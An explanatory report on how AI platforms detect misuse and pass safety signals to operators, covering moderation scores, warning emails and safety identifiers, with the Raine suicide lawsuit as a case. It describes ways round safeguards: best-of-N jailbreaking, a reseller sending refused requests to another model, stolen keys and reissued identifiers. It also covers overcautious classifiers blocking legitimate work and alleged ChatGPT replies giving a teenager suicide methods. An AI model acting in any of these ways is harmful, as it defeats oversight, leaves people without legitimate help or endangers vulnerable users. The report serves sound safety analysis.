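# How AI platforms pass safety warnings to the applications built on them

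## The companies in an AI deployment, and what each can see and stop

Most products that use a large language model involve several companies. One develops the model, another may run it in its data centers, and a third builds the application that people use. The companies that develop, host and serve the model (together, the platform layer) run automated systems that look for harmful use. When these systems find something, they can produce a safety signal, which may be a score, an error code, a refusal, an email or an alert. Whether the signal prevents any harm depends largely on who receives it, because the company that detects a problem often cannot identify the person behind it or stop them.

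For example, a sixteen-year-old might use a school tutoring application for chemistry homework and, over several evenings, ask it how to make a toxic gas, each time phrasing the request as a textbook exercise. The student types into a page that the tutoring company runs. The company's server adds its own instructions and the earlier conversation, attaches an API key (a secret string that identifies the company's account) and sends everything to a cloud host, where the model produces an answer. The answer returns to the student through the company's server. The cloud host has the text and knows which company's account sent it, but doesn't have the student's name, the school or the chemistry syllabus.

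The company that developed the model, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, is the provider. The tutoring company, which builds and controls the application, is the operator. The student is the end user and often has no account with the provider. The cloud host, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft Azure, runs the model on its own machines and bills the operator for it. Some operators add a gateway, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to the provider or host that will answer them. An operator may use all three kinds of supplier. Khan Academy, the nonprofit behind the AI tutor Khanmigo, lists Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and the gateway OpenRouter among the suppliers of its AI features.

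A model can also use external tools through a tool call, a structured request for another program to do something, such as send an email or change a record. The companies that run those programs know very little about the conversation. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, is designed so that the operator's application keeps the full conversation and gives each tool only the context it needs. This is good for privacy, but it also means that a school's email system can't use the earlier conversation to tell a strange message from a sensible one.

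A cloud host also changes what the provider can see. AWS runs other companies' models in accounts its own staff operate, and states that the providers have no access to those accounts. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS retains some traffic for abuse checks, depending on the model, and does not share the retained text with providers. Another version of the same page states that AWS may share anonymized classifier metrics with them. So if the tutoring company reaches its model through AWS, AWS rather than the provider is in a position to notice the student, and the provider may learn only that some category of harm has become more common.

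| Party | One request | Traffic across many customers | User's identity | Purpose | Effects of an action | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Yes, on its own service; often not through a cloud host | Yes, with the same limit | A code at most | Only what the text reveals | Only what the application reports back to the model | Refuse an output, suspend the operator's account |
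| Cloud host | Yes, within its data rules | Yes, for its own customers | A code at most | Only what the text reveals | Only what the application reports back to the model | Block a request, suspend the operator's account |
| Gateway | Yes, in transit | Yes, for its own customers | A code at most | Little | Little | Stop forwarding requests, suspend the operator's account |
| Operator | Yes | No, only its own application | Yes, if users log in | Usually | Often | Withhold an output, cancel a tool call, suspend the user, contact the person |
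| End user | Their own | No | Their own | Yes | Often | Stop, or report a problem |
| External tool | Only the call it receives | Only calls to itself | Sometimes | Little | Yes, in its own system | Reject the call, sometimes reverse it |

The "code" in the table is a safety identifier, a pseudonym that the operator attaches to each end user's requests. Gateways can forward it, as Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes, but only the operator can identify the person behind it.

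In any single case, the operator has most of the useful powers. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises operators to make users log in, have a human review outputs before anyone relies on them, restrict what users can enter, and give users a way to report problems that a human monitors. A model provider can do almost none of this itself. When Khan Academy's moderation system flags a child's chat, an email goes to the parent or teacher. A model provider couldn't send that email because it doesn't know who the teacher is. A provider can do more when it is also the operator. In ChatGPT, OpenAI may notify a parent by email, text message or push notification when its system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress in a teenager whose account the parent has linked.

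### Classifiers and false positives

Detection usually begins with a classifier, an automated system that sorts requests or outputs into risk categories. AWS's classifiers, for example, assign a type of harm and a level of confidence. The company running a classifier has to decide how much suspicion is enough to act on. The classifier will sometimes flag legitimate activity as harmful (a false positive) and sometimes miss harmful activity (a false negative). A stricter setting produces more false positives and fewer false negatives.

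Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, which a less capable model answered instead. As a safety margin, the classifier deliberately blocked questions that were very likely harmless, because Anthropic judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses, retrained it, and cut biology-related blocks by about 85% in its own testing. The remaining blocks cover virology, toxicology and molecular design, which include a good deal of legitimate professional work.

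Some false positives occur because filters lack context that retraining can't supply. In *Azure AI Foundry Agent*, a post on a Microsoft support forum, JDA (2026) described a forensic engineering firm where a violence filter cut off answers when staff searched their own case files for forklift accidents. The files described injuries because the firm investigated them. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* acknowledges that safety mechanisms of this kind cannot distinguish malicious intent from legitimate business need, and police analysts who read threats or clinicians who process crisis notes may be blocked by them.

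The rarer harmful requests are, the larger the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred would be correct. A platform that suspended an account at every flag would mostly suspend innocent customers, so platforms tend to wait for repeated flags or a human review.

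Human review can also make a detector seem better than it is. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a detector for prompt injection (instructions that an attacker hides in material a model reads) that could also refer cases to a human reviewer. The detector caught 94.77% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 11.70%, if referrals count as detections. The figures for the same run fall to 0.80% and 1.51% if only outright denials count. The detector referred 68.5% of all traffic. Nearly all of its detections therefore depended on someone reading the referrals, and in a commercial deployment that person would often have to work for the operator.

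### Checks that hold a response back, and checks that run alongside

A synchronous check holds a response back until the check has finished. Asynchronous monitoring runs alongside or after the activity, so an action may finish before anyone flags it.

Microsoft offers two streaming modes for the same filter. In the default mode that Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes, the service collects the model's output in a buffer, runs the filter on each chunk and releases only what passes. In the asynchronous mode, which operators choose for speed, the text appears as the model produces it, and the warning follows within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. That is about 160 words of English, enough to contain a dangerous instruction. Microsoft advises operators who use this mode to have their application redact text that is already on the screen.

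If a user may be violating OpenAI's policies, OpenAI can delay the streamed response while it runs additional checks. If a check fails, no text appears. Other users get their responses at the normal speed.

Late warnings are a bigger problem when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks through tools. An application can remove a paragraph from the screen after a warning arrives, but it can't unsend an email. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, the documentation for a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions asynchronously, warns that an action may already be complete when the system identifies a concern, and that stopping the conversation does not undo it. OpenAI therefore tells operators to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions, which is a synchronous check that the operator controls.

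Holding everything back until it has passed a check would add delay, and for some kinds of misuse the evidence does not yet exist when the check runs. The student's first question about the gas is ordinary homework, and the questions look odd only by the fifth evening. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an example Anthropic gives, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through, and each may look harmless. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues from such cases that effective detection requires storing traffic and comparing it across time and accounts. Anthropic was defending an unpopular data-retention policy when it wrote this, but the reasoning holds, because a check that discards each request after looking at it cannot find a pattern spread over hundreds.

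### The five parts of a safety signal

Suppose the classifier is right about the student. What happens next depends on what the system detected, who receives the message, how much it contains, when it arrives, and what the recipient can do about it. A failure in any one of these makes the detection useless.

A safety filter's decision can reach the application company as an error that looks like a software fault. At the forensic engineering firm, the violence filter's decision appeared as an error about an aborted stream buffer. A tutoring company that got the same error when the filter flagged its student would probably file a bug report and try again.

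The message may also go to the wrong person. AWS sends its questions about suspected violations to the email address on the customer's account, and reminds customers to keep that address current and monitored. Microsoft also emails customers once it has confirmed abuse, and usually lets them explain. In a small company, the address on the account may belong to whoever set up the billing. Choosing a recipient is even harder inside the operator's own organization. According to Khan Academy's *What happens if my child or student's Khanmigo conversation gets flagged?*, an alert about a school assignment goes to the teacher who set the assignment. Outside an assignment, the alert goes to the student's primary teachers but not to co-teachers. If the student has a school account and a linked parent, the parent gets no alert and has to look in the chat history.

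A common complaint is that warnings contain too little information. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer described receiving a warning and appealing it without learning which prompt had caused the problem or which policy applied, and so could not tell what to change. OpenAI's newer alerts about agents can also arrive with the reason left blank. Khan Academy's alerts identify the conversation, but those sent to teachers have the same format at every level of severity, so an alert about the toxic gas would look just like one about swearing.

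Even a good warning can arrive too late. Under the rules OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, OpenAI sends the warning email after an organization has repeatedly reached a high risk threshold, so the student may have had the answer for days by the time it arrives.

The recipient of a warning also has to be able to act on it. If the misuse continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the tutoring company's access to the model, and all its other students lose their tutor. The company can suspend just the one student, but this achieves little if the student can open a new account, which OpenAI asks operators to prevent. Sometimes even the platform's strongest measure doesn't stop the misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how a subscriber used Claude to build a phone-surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the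 account, but the ban did not affect the finished system because it ran on local models in Mali.

### Patterns, context and dishonest operators

There is a good case for sending warnings to the operator and letting it decide. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that no single entity controls the whole chain, and that placing the whole burden on one party makes it answer for things it doesn't know about. The tutoring company, for example, can check whether the class is studying gases this month. The regulated businesses that Anthropic consulted wanted their own people to review flags, since those people already have the training and clearance to read the material. Anthropic agrees that a human reviewer helps by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that software suppliers have sometimes pushed risk management onto end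 users, which works badly when the responsible party lacks practical control. An operator that receives a flag without the underlying evidence is in much the same position.

The argument against warning operators is that an operator may be the abuser. Anthropic's threat report describes a network of fake dating apps built to defraud their users. A fraud warning would mainly help the operator of such an app work out what to disguise.

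The operator may also be a victim. Criminals steal API keys from companies that use AI, and the criminals' traffic then appears to come from those companies. One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the activity blended in with the owners'. A quick, detailed warning to the operator is the right response in these cases, because the operator can revoke the key.

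The platform may be unable to tell these situations apart. Dangerous chemistry questions on the tutoring company's key might come from one student, from a thief, or from a company that only pretends to teach chemistry. The platform has to decide how much to disclose before it knows which, so it can disclose too much or too little. In May 2026 an Anthropic classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request led investigators to a reseller that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic did not assert that the scientists intended harm, but the reseller's developer had treated Claude's refusals as a customer-service problem and built a mechanism that sent refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts,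 and the operator was back within days.

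## 2022 to 2025: content flags, account warnings and identifiers for end users

The simplest safety signal is a score for a piece of text or an image, which the operator may use or ignore. In 2022 OpenAI launched its moderation endpoint, a free classifier that operators can call separately from the model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Google's Gemini models and AWS's Bedrock service offer filters that can report similar findings alongside a model's answer. These scores apply to the content and are not accusations against a user.

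### Content flags and scores

An operator sends text or an image to the moderation endpoint and gets back a structured record. In OpenAI's documented format, `flagged` is true if the classifier rates the content as potentially harmful. The `categories` field marks each of 13 categories, such as harassment, self-harm instructions and graphic violence, as true or false, and `category_scores` gives the classifier's confidence in each from 0 to 1. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence. The endpoint doesn't block content, so an operator that wants to keep war films away from children has to write code to block them, while a film archive can ignore the score.

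The list of categories limits what an operator can learn. None of the 13 is about chemistry or biology. The student's question to the tutoring application about a toxic gas would come under "illicit", which covers instructions for illegal acts, but only if the classifier detected the risk despite the homework phrasing. If the student sent only a photo of the question, the endpoint would return a zero for "illicit" without checking the photo for it, because it checks that category only in text.

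Operators can now request moderation scores and an answer in the same call. The model answers normally, and the scores for the input and the output come back with the text. If the application streams the answer, the scores arrive only when the answer is finished. If moderation fails, the record contains an error in place of scores, and an application that treats missing scores as a clean result would let everything through. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can trigger a flag, because the model may discuss the harmful thing it is declining to help with.

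In a forum post titled *New feature*, one developer objected that these combined scores don't stop a flagged input from reaching the model. The operator can hide a bad answer from its user, but the request has already gone through OpenAI's systems under the operator's name. To avoid that, the operator has to wait for a result from the separate endpoint before calling the model, which slows every answer.

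Azure's filter blocks some content and reports on the rest. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each response can include a severity (safe, low, medium or high) and a `filtered` field that records whether the filter removed the content. For risks such as jailbreak attempts or copied code, Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* lists a `detected` field instead of a severity. If `detected` is true and `filtered` is false, the content went through with a warning to the operator.

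By default, Azure blocks content rated medium or high severity and allows content rated low. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, any customer can raise or lower that threshold, but a customer needs Microsoft's approval to turn off blocking for the four harm categories and receive only annotations. The forensic engineering firm whose accident files set off the violence filter could have set Azure to block only high-severity content. To receive only annotations, it would have had to apply for approval. Only "managed customers" can apply, and Microsoft is not currently granting that status.

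Microsoft doesn't offer the annotation-only option for agents. A guardrail (a set of filter settings) on an agent completely replaces the one on the underlying model, so if the agent's settings omit tool calls, the filter doesn't scan them. Operators have to read the documentation carefully, because its newer table of thresholds wrongly labels "low" the least restrictive setting. The older page correctly calls "low" the strictest, since it flags the most content.

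Google gives content separate scores for how likely it is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. Google's *Safety and content filters*, which covers Gemini on Google Cloud, includes an example of a blocked answer whose "dangerous content" rating has a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43. The operator can set the filter to use both scores or probability alone. The `BLOCK_NONE` setting returns the scores without blocking, but Google restricts who may use it. The `OFF` setting returns no scores and has been the default since Gemini 2.5 Flash, so an operator that hasn't changed the settings gets none.

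Google also sells Gemini through a separate developer service, where the filters are off by default too. Google explains in *Safety settings* that the models are safe enough by themselves for most uses. The answers may be safe enough, but with the filters off, the operator has no record of which users keep asking for dangerous ones. When a filter blocks something, the request fails with an error code such as `safety` or `jailbreak`. Google blocks some material, such as content that endangers children, whatever settings the operator chooses.

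Bedrock Guardrails can block content, mask personal details with tags such as {NAME}, or detect content without acting on it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents detect mode as a way to test settings before using them on customers. In its example, a filter set to high strength detects violence with low confidence and takes no action. The filter would have blocked the text if blocking had been on, so the operator can choose a lower strength. In June 2026 AWS added a detect-only interface that returns scores between 0 and 1. An operator can call it at any point in an agent's work. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* suggests calling it, among other places, just before the application runs a tool the model has requested, when the operator can still cancel the action.

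| Tool | What the operator gets | What it blocks | How to get a report without a block | If the operator changes nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | Flag, categories, confidence scores | Nothing | Every result is a report | No scores, because the operator has to ask for them |
| Azure OpenAI filters | Severity or detection, and whether the filter removed the content | Content at or above the chosen severity | Automatic below the threshold; above it, with Microsoft's approval | Blocks medium and high severity |
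| Gemini on Google Cloud | Probability, severity, whether the filter blocked | Content at or above the chosen level | `BLOCK_NONE`, which Google restricts | Adjustable filters off, no ratings |
| Bedrock Guardrails | Type of harm, confidence, action taken | Content that the chosen filter strength catches | Detect mode | No guardrail, because the operator has to set one up |

Operators also have to recheck their thresholds over time. OpenAI keeps upgrading the classifier behind its endpoint and warns that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. Google leaves the adjustable filter for a released model unchanged, so its operators have to recheck only when they move to a new model.

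### Early research on monitoring customers

A content score covers one request at a time. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, proposed that providers should also watch how each customer uses a service over weeks or months. The University of Cambridge group wrote before chatbots were common, and its main example was face recognition. A company could buy face recognition with a few clicks, and the provider would not know whether the company was using it to sort holiday photographs or to follow protesters.

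In the proposed design, one component collects data on who called the service, when and how often, which the provider mostly has already because it bills by the request. The component can also collect the images, the results, and profiles of typical use. A second component checks all this against "misuse indicators". A very high rate of face requests, or many faces in one image, might mean surveillance of a population. Repeated searches for the same face might mean that the customer is tracking someone. A combination of indicators could reveal more than any single one. For example, a customer whose images keep containing both faces and placards may be monitoring demonstrations.

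These indicators only work for harms that someone has foreseen, so the group also suggested looking for customers whose behavior suddenly changes or differs from everyone else's. A follow-up the next year, *Monitoring AI Services for Misuse* by Javadi, Norval and colleagues, tested some of these ideas with clustering, a statistical method that groups similar items. Clustering the numerical codes that a face service produces showed promise for estimating how many different people a customer had processed. Clustering customers by their usage revealed both common patterns and outliers.

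The 2020 paper also explains why a provider might prefer not to monitor its customers. Under European data protection law, processing some information, such as data about health or religion, usually requires the explicit consent of the person concerned. A provider can't tell whose consent it needs until it has examined the data, and it may not be allowed to examine the data without consent. European law at the time also protected companies that passively hosted illegal material, so long as they didn't know about it. Javadi and colleagues were unsure whether AI services qualified. If they did, a provider that monitored its customers might lose the protection or acquire a duty to act, so it might choose to "play dumb".

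The proposal's indicators applied to the customer, meaning the company with the account. If one user of a photo application was stalking someone, the indicators would point to the application's developer rather than the user, a gap that became important later.

### Warning emails

Language model providers adopted much the same approach. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse* describes tracking violations by customer, with rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions and human reviews. Anthropic still warns Claude API customers when violations across their entire account reach a threshold, so an operator with thousands of users has to work out which of them sent the bad requests.

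OpenAI's warnings were similar. In March 2025 it sent one by mistake, and a developer posted the text in *False Child exploitation policy violation warning from OpenAI?!*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. According to the email, the organization's use had produced "a high volume of requests" that violated policy on the exploitation, harm or sexualization of children. OpenAI gave the organization 14 days to fix the problem, threatened suspension for repeated or serious violations, and recommended its free moderation endpoint. The email did not include the flagged requests, when they were made or which users made them.

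The developer who started the thread was building an application that summarizes photographs of wine menus. Nobody else had the API key, which had been idle for 24 days. Another developer, who used the API to extract data from transfer receipts, appealed and asked for an example of the misuse. OpenAI Support replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the warning and would not consider further appeals. Then an OpenAI employee wrote in the thread that "we sent this warning to too many organizations by mistake", and apologies followed.

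Large email systems sometimes make mistakes, and OpenAI admitted this one quickly. The appeal is more troubling, because a developer with a plausible case asked for a single example, and OpenAI would have discovered that there was none if its review had required one. The warning gave developers nothing to check, so they searched their logs for an offense that hadn't happened, and several learned that the warning was false only by comparing notes with strangers.

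Other complaints on the forum are harder to judge because they give only the customer's side. *Open AI account blocked without clear reason* compares the notice to being accused of breaking the law without being told which law. *Clearer Warning Messages When Requests Exceed the Scope of Information* objects that OpenAI banned organizations over requests that its own free moderation tool would have passed. It adds that OpenAI could have used the `user` field, in which operators already sent a code for each user, to tell the operator which user was responsible. The complaint about moderation is fair if OpenAI enforces rules that the tool doesn't test for, such as those on chemistry and biology.

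OpenAI has said little publicly about why its warnings are so brief. It comes closest in its advice on identifying end users, where it writes that a stable code for each user helps it give the operator "specific feedback about policy violations". If the operator sends no code, OpenAI can't tell it which user was involved. But OpenAI could still supply the time of a request or an excerpt, so missing codes only partly explain the brevity.

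A better reason for withholding details is that they could help a dishonest operator, like the one behind the fake dating apps, evade detection. An operator who learns which requests a classifier caught also learns which ones it missed. The Cambridge group's follow-up listed circumvention as a consideration in designing a misuse indicator. This risk is a good reason to keep exact thresholds secret, but a weaker one for withholding the category of harm. An honest operator that gets neither a category nor a user code has almost nothing to investigate.

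The guidance has since improved. In November 2026, OpenAI told customers to check their notification for the reason and next steps, and described separate ways to appeal warnings, suspensions and closures. Practice earlier in the year was less consistent. *API Organization Deactivated Without Prior Warning*, by a software developer in Kazakhstan, reports that OpenAI deactivated his organization on March 30, 2026 and rejected his appeal in under a day, naming no policy either time.

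### The process OpenAI introduced with GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published a fixed sequence for dealing with dangerous requests, aimed mainly at biology and chemistry. For the operator's organization as a whole, OpenAI describes these steps:

1. A classifier sorts each request to GPT-5 by level of risk.
2. If the organization repeatedly reaches a high level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
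3. The operator has a stated period, usually seven days, to stop the requests.
4. If they continue after that, OpenAI ends the organization's access to GPT-5, and every request fails.

The deadline was seven days, compared with 14 in the email of March 2025. The more important change was that OpenAI can also act against individual end users if the operator sends a safety identifier with each request.

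The mildest of these measures is the delayed stream, which holds back the response to a suspect user while extra checks run. The operator may notice only an unusually slow answer, and OpenAI suggests showing the user a loading spinner. This makes sense as a first response to weak evidence, because a harmless user loses only a few seconds.

When OpenAI has high confidence in a violation, it blocks the identifier from its models. Every later GPT-5 request with that identifier gets an "identifier blocked" error. The operator can tell from the error which user is affected, because it sent the identifier. Since September 2026, operators can also have notices about identifiers sent to their own systems.

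OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier, so a toxicology student whom the classifier wrongly flagged would stay blocked even if OpenAI agreed that the flag was a mistake. The operator could get around the block by giving the student a new identifier, which the request format does not prevent. But a dishonest operator could do the same for a real attacker, and OpenAI would have no direct way to tell the two cases apart.

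### How safety identifiers work

Before GPT-5, OpenAI's API already had an optional field, `user`, for sending a code for each user. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* explains that `safety_identifier` replaced it and serves the same purpose. The `user` field still works for images. OpenAI uses `user` only if `safety_identifier` is missing or empty.

Microsoft had already used the `user` field for monitoring. In 2024 it announced a preview of a feature that included a report on potentially abusive end users (Qiyang, 2024). For each identifier in that field, the report gives the operator an abuse score from 0 to 1, the trend in that score and the share of the user's requests that were abusive, broken down by type of harm. Microsoft stores these details in a database that the operator owns, and advises the operator to combine them with other evidence before slowing or suspending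 anyone's access. This suits cases where context matters, because the operator can review the user before acting. However, the report has no effect if the operator never opens it, whereas OpenAI's block is automatic.

OpenAI asks operators to hash the username or email address instead of sending it. A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same email address always gives the same string, so OpenAI can link a user's requests over time, but it can't run the function backwards to get the address. The operator keeps a table that matches each string to an account, so it can look up the person if OpenAI flags the string.

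Hashing an email address does not fully protect privacy, because anyone who has a list of addresses can hash each one and look for matches. Operators can avoid this problem by using a random code stored with the account or by mixing a secret key into the hash. Vercel, whose gateway forwards identifiers, accepts either a random code or a hash of an internal user number.

The identifier applies only to the request it is sent with, and OpenAI doesn't carry it over from one API or session to another. If the tutoring company adds image generation to its chat application, its programmers have to attach the same code to each image request. OpenAI doesn't give a reason, but the arrangement follows from the fact that end users have no OpenAI account where it could store the code. If the programmers forget, a flagged image will count against the organization without being linked to a user.

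OpenAI's Realtime API, which handles live voice conversations, can let a user's device connect to OpenAI with a temporary key. The operator's server puts the identifier in the request that creates the key, which ties the identifier to the session. If the user's device sent the identifier instead, the user could change it.

For people who haven't logged in, OpenAI accepts a session ID, a code that lasts for one visit and connects the requests made during it. In many applications, though, a blocked visitor could get a new session by clearing the browser's cookies.

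### One attacker among 10,000 users

Suppose the tutoring company has 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day, or 200,000 in total. One of them isn't a student at all and signed up to get instructions for making a chemical weapon. On a given day the attacker sends 50 dangerous requests, and OpenAI's classifier flags all of them. It also wrongly flags one in every thousand harmless requests, which adds about 200. (All these numbers are invented.)

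Without identifiers for end users, OpenAI sees only that one tutoring company's requests produced about 250 flags, up from about 200 the day before. The increase could come from an attacker or from chemistry classes studying poisons that week. If the total is high enough, the company receives an error and an email, and has about seven days to find the person responsible. It can search its own logs, but these may by then contain well over a million requests, and the free moderation endpoint has no category for chemical weapons to help narrow the search. If the company fails to find the attacker and the attacks continue, OpenAI cuts off the company's access, and its 9,999 other users lose the tutor too.

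With identifiers, OpenAI can see that the 200 false flags are spread across thousands of codes, hardly any of which has more than one, while a single code has 50. It can delay that user's responses and then block the code, while everyone else's lessons continue. The identifiers therefore make the attacker easier to detect, as well as allowing a more targeted penalty. When it suspects hacking, OpenAI may similarly suspend a whole organization that sends no identifiers but only the affected user of one that does, after human review and warnings.

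The attacker then opens a second account with a new email address. The company's server hashes the new address into a new code with no history, so OpenAI has to start collecting evidence again. If each account gets ten dangerous requests through before it is blocked, an attacker with twenty email addresses can get 200 through. The violations also keep adding up for the organization, and OpenAI warns that the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations, even if it uses identifiers. The 9,999 innocent users could therefore still be cut off eventually.

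How well the block works therefore depends on how well the operator controls new accounts. OpenAI suggests linking the login to an existing Google or Facebook account, and notes that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. If the operator can tell that two accounts share a payment card, it can give both the same identifier, so the second account is blocked from the start. A tutoring service that only enrolls students from school registers can control new accounts much more easily than a free application open to anyone. Stricter checks also keep out legitimate users who have no card or would rather not hand over identification, so a small operator may reasonably decide against them until it gets its first warning.

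### When a gateway drops the identifier

This works only if the code reaches the provider. If the tutoring company sends its traffic through a gateway, the gateway has to copy the identifier into the request it forwards, and providers use different names for the field. Vercel's gateway puts it in `safety_identifier` for OpenAI's models and for models that Meta serves, and in `metadata.user_id` for Anthropic's. If one provider fails and the gateway tries another, it sends the code to that provider too.

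Suppose instead that the company uses a gateway that forwards the text but drops the code. OpenAI still accepts the requests because the identifier is optional, and the company's own records show a code on every one. But OpenAI sees 250 flags with no users attached, as if the company had never adopted identifiers, and the company's first sign of trouble may be a warning to the whole organization. If the gateway buys access to the model through its own account, the organization at risk is the gateway's, and one attacker on a tutoring application could endanger service for every other company that uses the gateway.

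Forwarding can also be incomplete. Vercel does not pass on its safety identifier with embedding requests, which turn text into numbers for search. Operators can use the older `user` field for these requests, but only OpenAI's embedding models receive it. The gap probably matters little, since embedding requests produce no readable answer.

The code's length is a more awkward problem, because OpenAI accepts up to 128 characters for images, while Vercel allows 64 and, in one of its request formats, cuts off anything longer. If an operator used the same 128-character hash to send image requests directly to OpenAI and chat requests through Vercel in that format, OpenAI would receive two different codes for each user. OpenAI could then block an attacker's chat but leave image generation open, and the operator would find no exact match for the blocked code in its table of users.

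## 2025 to early 2026: incidents that showed the gap between detecting harm and stopping it

Safety identifiers help a provider that can see dangerous requests but can't tell who sent them. OpenAI doesn't have that problem with ChatGPT, because it develops the model, runs the application and holds the user's account. Yet two of the most serious failures of this period involved ChatGPT: the suicide of a California teenager in April 2025 and a mass shooting in Canada in February 2026. A third incident involved a talking teddy bear from a separate operator. The lawsuits over the two ChatGPT cases are still in court, so much of the published detail comes from one side's filings.

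### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on April 11, 2025, at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's law firm, Edelson, filed in San Francisco, he told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in December 2024 and about several suicide attempts the following spring. The complaint quotes ChatGPT giving him information about methods, in one case after he said he was working on a fictional character. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to hide the evidence from his family.

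The complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and image as it arrived, and flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that the user was 16, and that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation. The same figures appear in the original complaint of August 2025, which Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes.

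By these figures, 196 of the 377 flagged messages scored 50% or lower, so many of the flags were weak evidence on their own. A teenager who mentions suicide once may be writing an essay about *Hamlet*. Twenty flags a week from a user recorded as 16 are much stronger evidence, but a system that scores each message separately doesn't combine them. According to the complaint, his last photograph, which showed what he was about to use, scored 0% for self-harm, although he and ChatGPT had by then discussed the method 42 times.

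The complaint doesn't explain how the lawyers obtained the scores. It attributes the 0% score to OpenAI's Moderation API, a free endpoint that any developer can call, so the lawyers may have run his messages and photographs through it after his death. If so, the figures show that OpenAI had a tool that could detect the danger in his messages, but they don't show that ChatGPT's own systems raised 377 flags at the time.

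In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times (Claims Journal, 2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms, which required a parent's permission and prohibited bypassing safety measures, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objected that the original complaint had quoted his chats selectively and said the company had given the court the transcripts under seal. The passages that Claims Journal quoted from the answer don't address the flag counts.

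ChatGPT could have recommended help 100 times and still given him dangerous information. The complaint describes it offering crisis resources and then continuing the conversation. On the day the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. A model may first point to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, give an answer it shouldn't. The complaint also cites OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o, the model he used, which scored 100% on self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests but 73.5% in longer conversations.

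OpenAI was best placed to act. The complaint points out that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce copyrighted books, so OpenAI knew how to make it decline a request. But according to the complaint, OpenAI had instructed the model in May 2024 never to "change or quit the conversation" when users discussed suicide. There is a reasonable argument for that instruction, since someone whom the chatbot cuts off may have nobody else to talk to. But that argument doesn't justify discussing suicide methods, because a model can refuse to do that and still continue the conversation.

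Adam's parents could have acted too, but they didn't know. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents only in September 2025. Under the policy it published that August, threats against other people went to human reviewers, who could refer them to the police. OpenAI did not refer self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. So even if a flag about Adam had reached an employee, OpenAI would have had no established way to warn anyone outside the company.

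The case is now part of a coordinated group of California lawsuits, which numbered 33 by December 2026 according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

Eight people died in the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on February 10, 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, about eight months earlier, but didn't tell the police. Much less of this sequence is in dispute, because OpenAI set it out in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and that human reviewers then considered both whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police.

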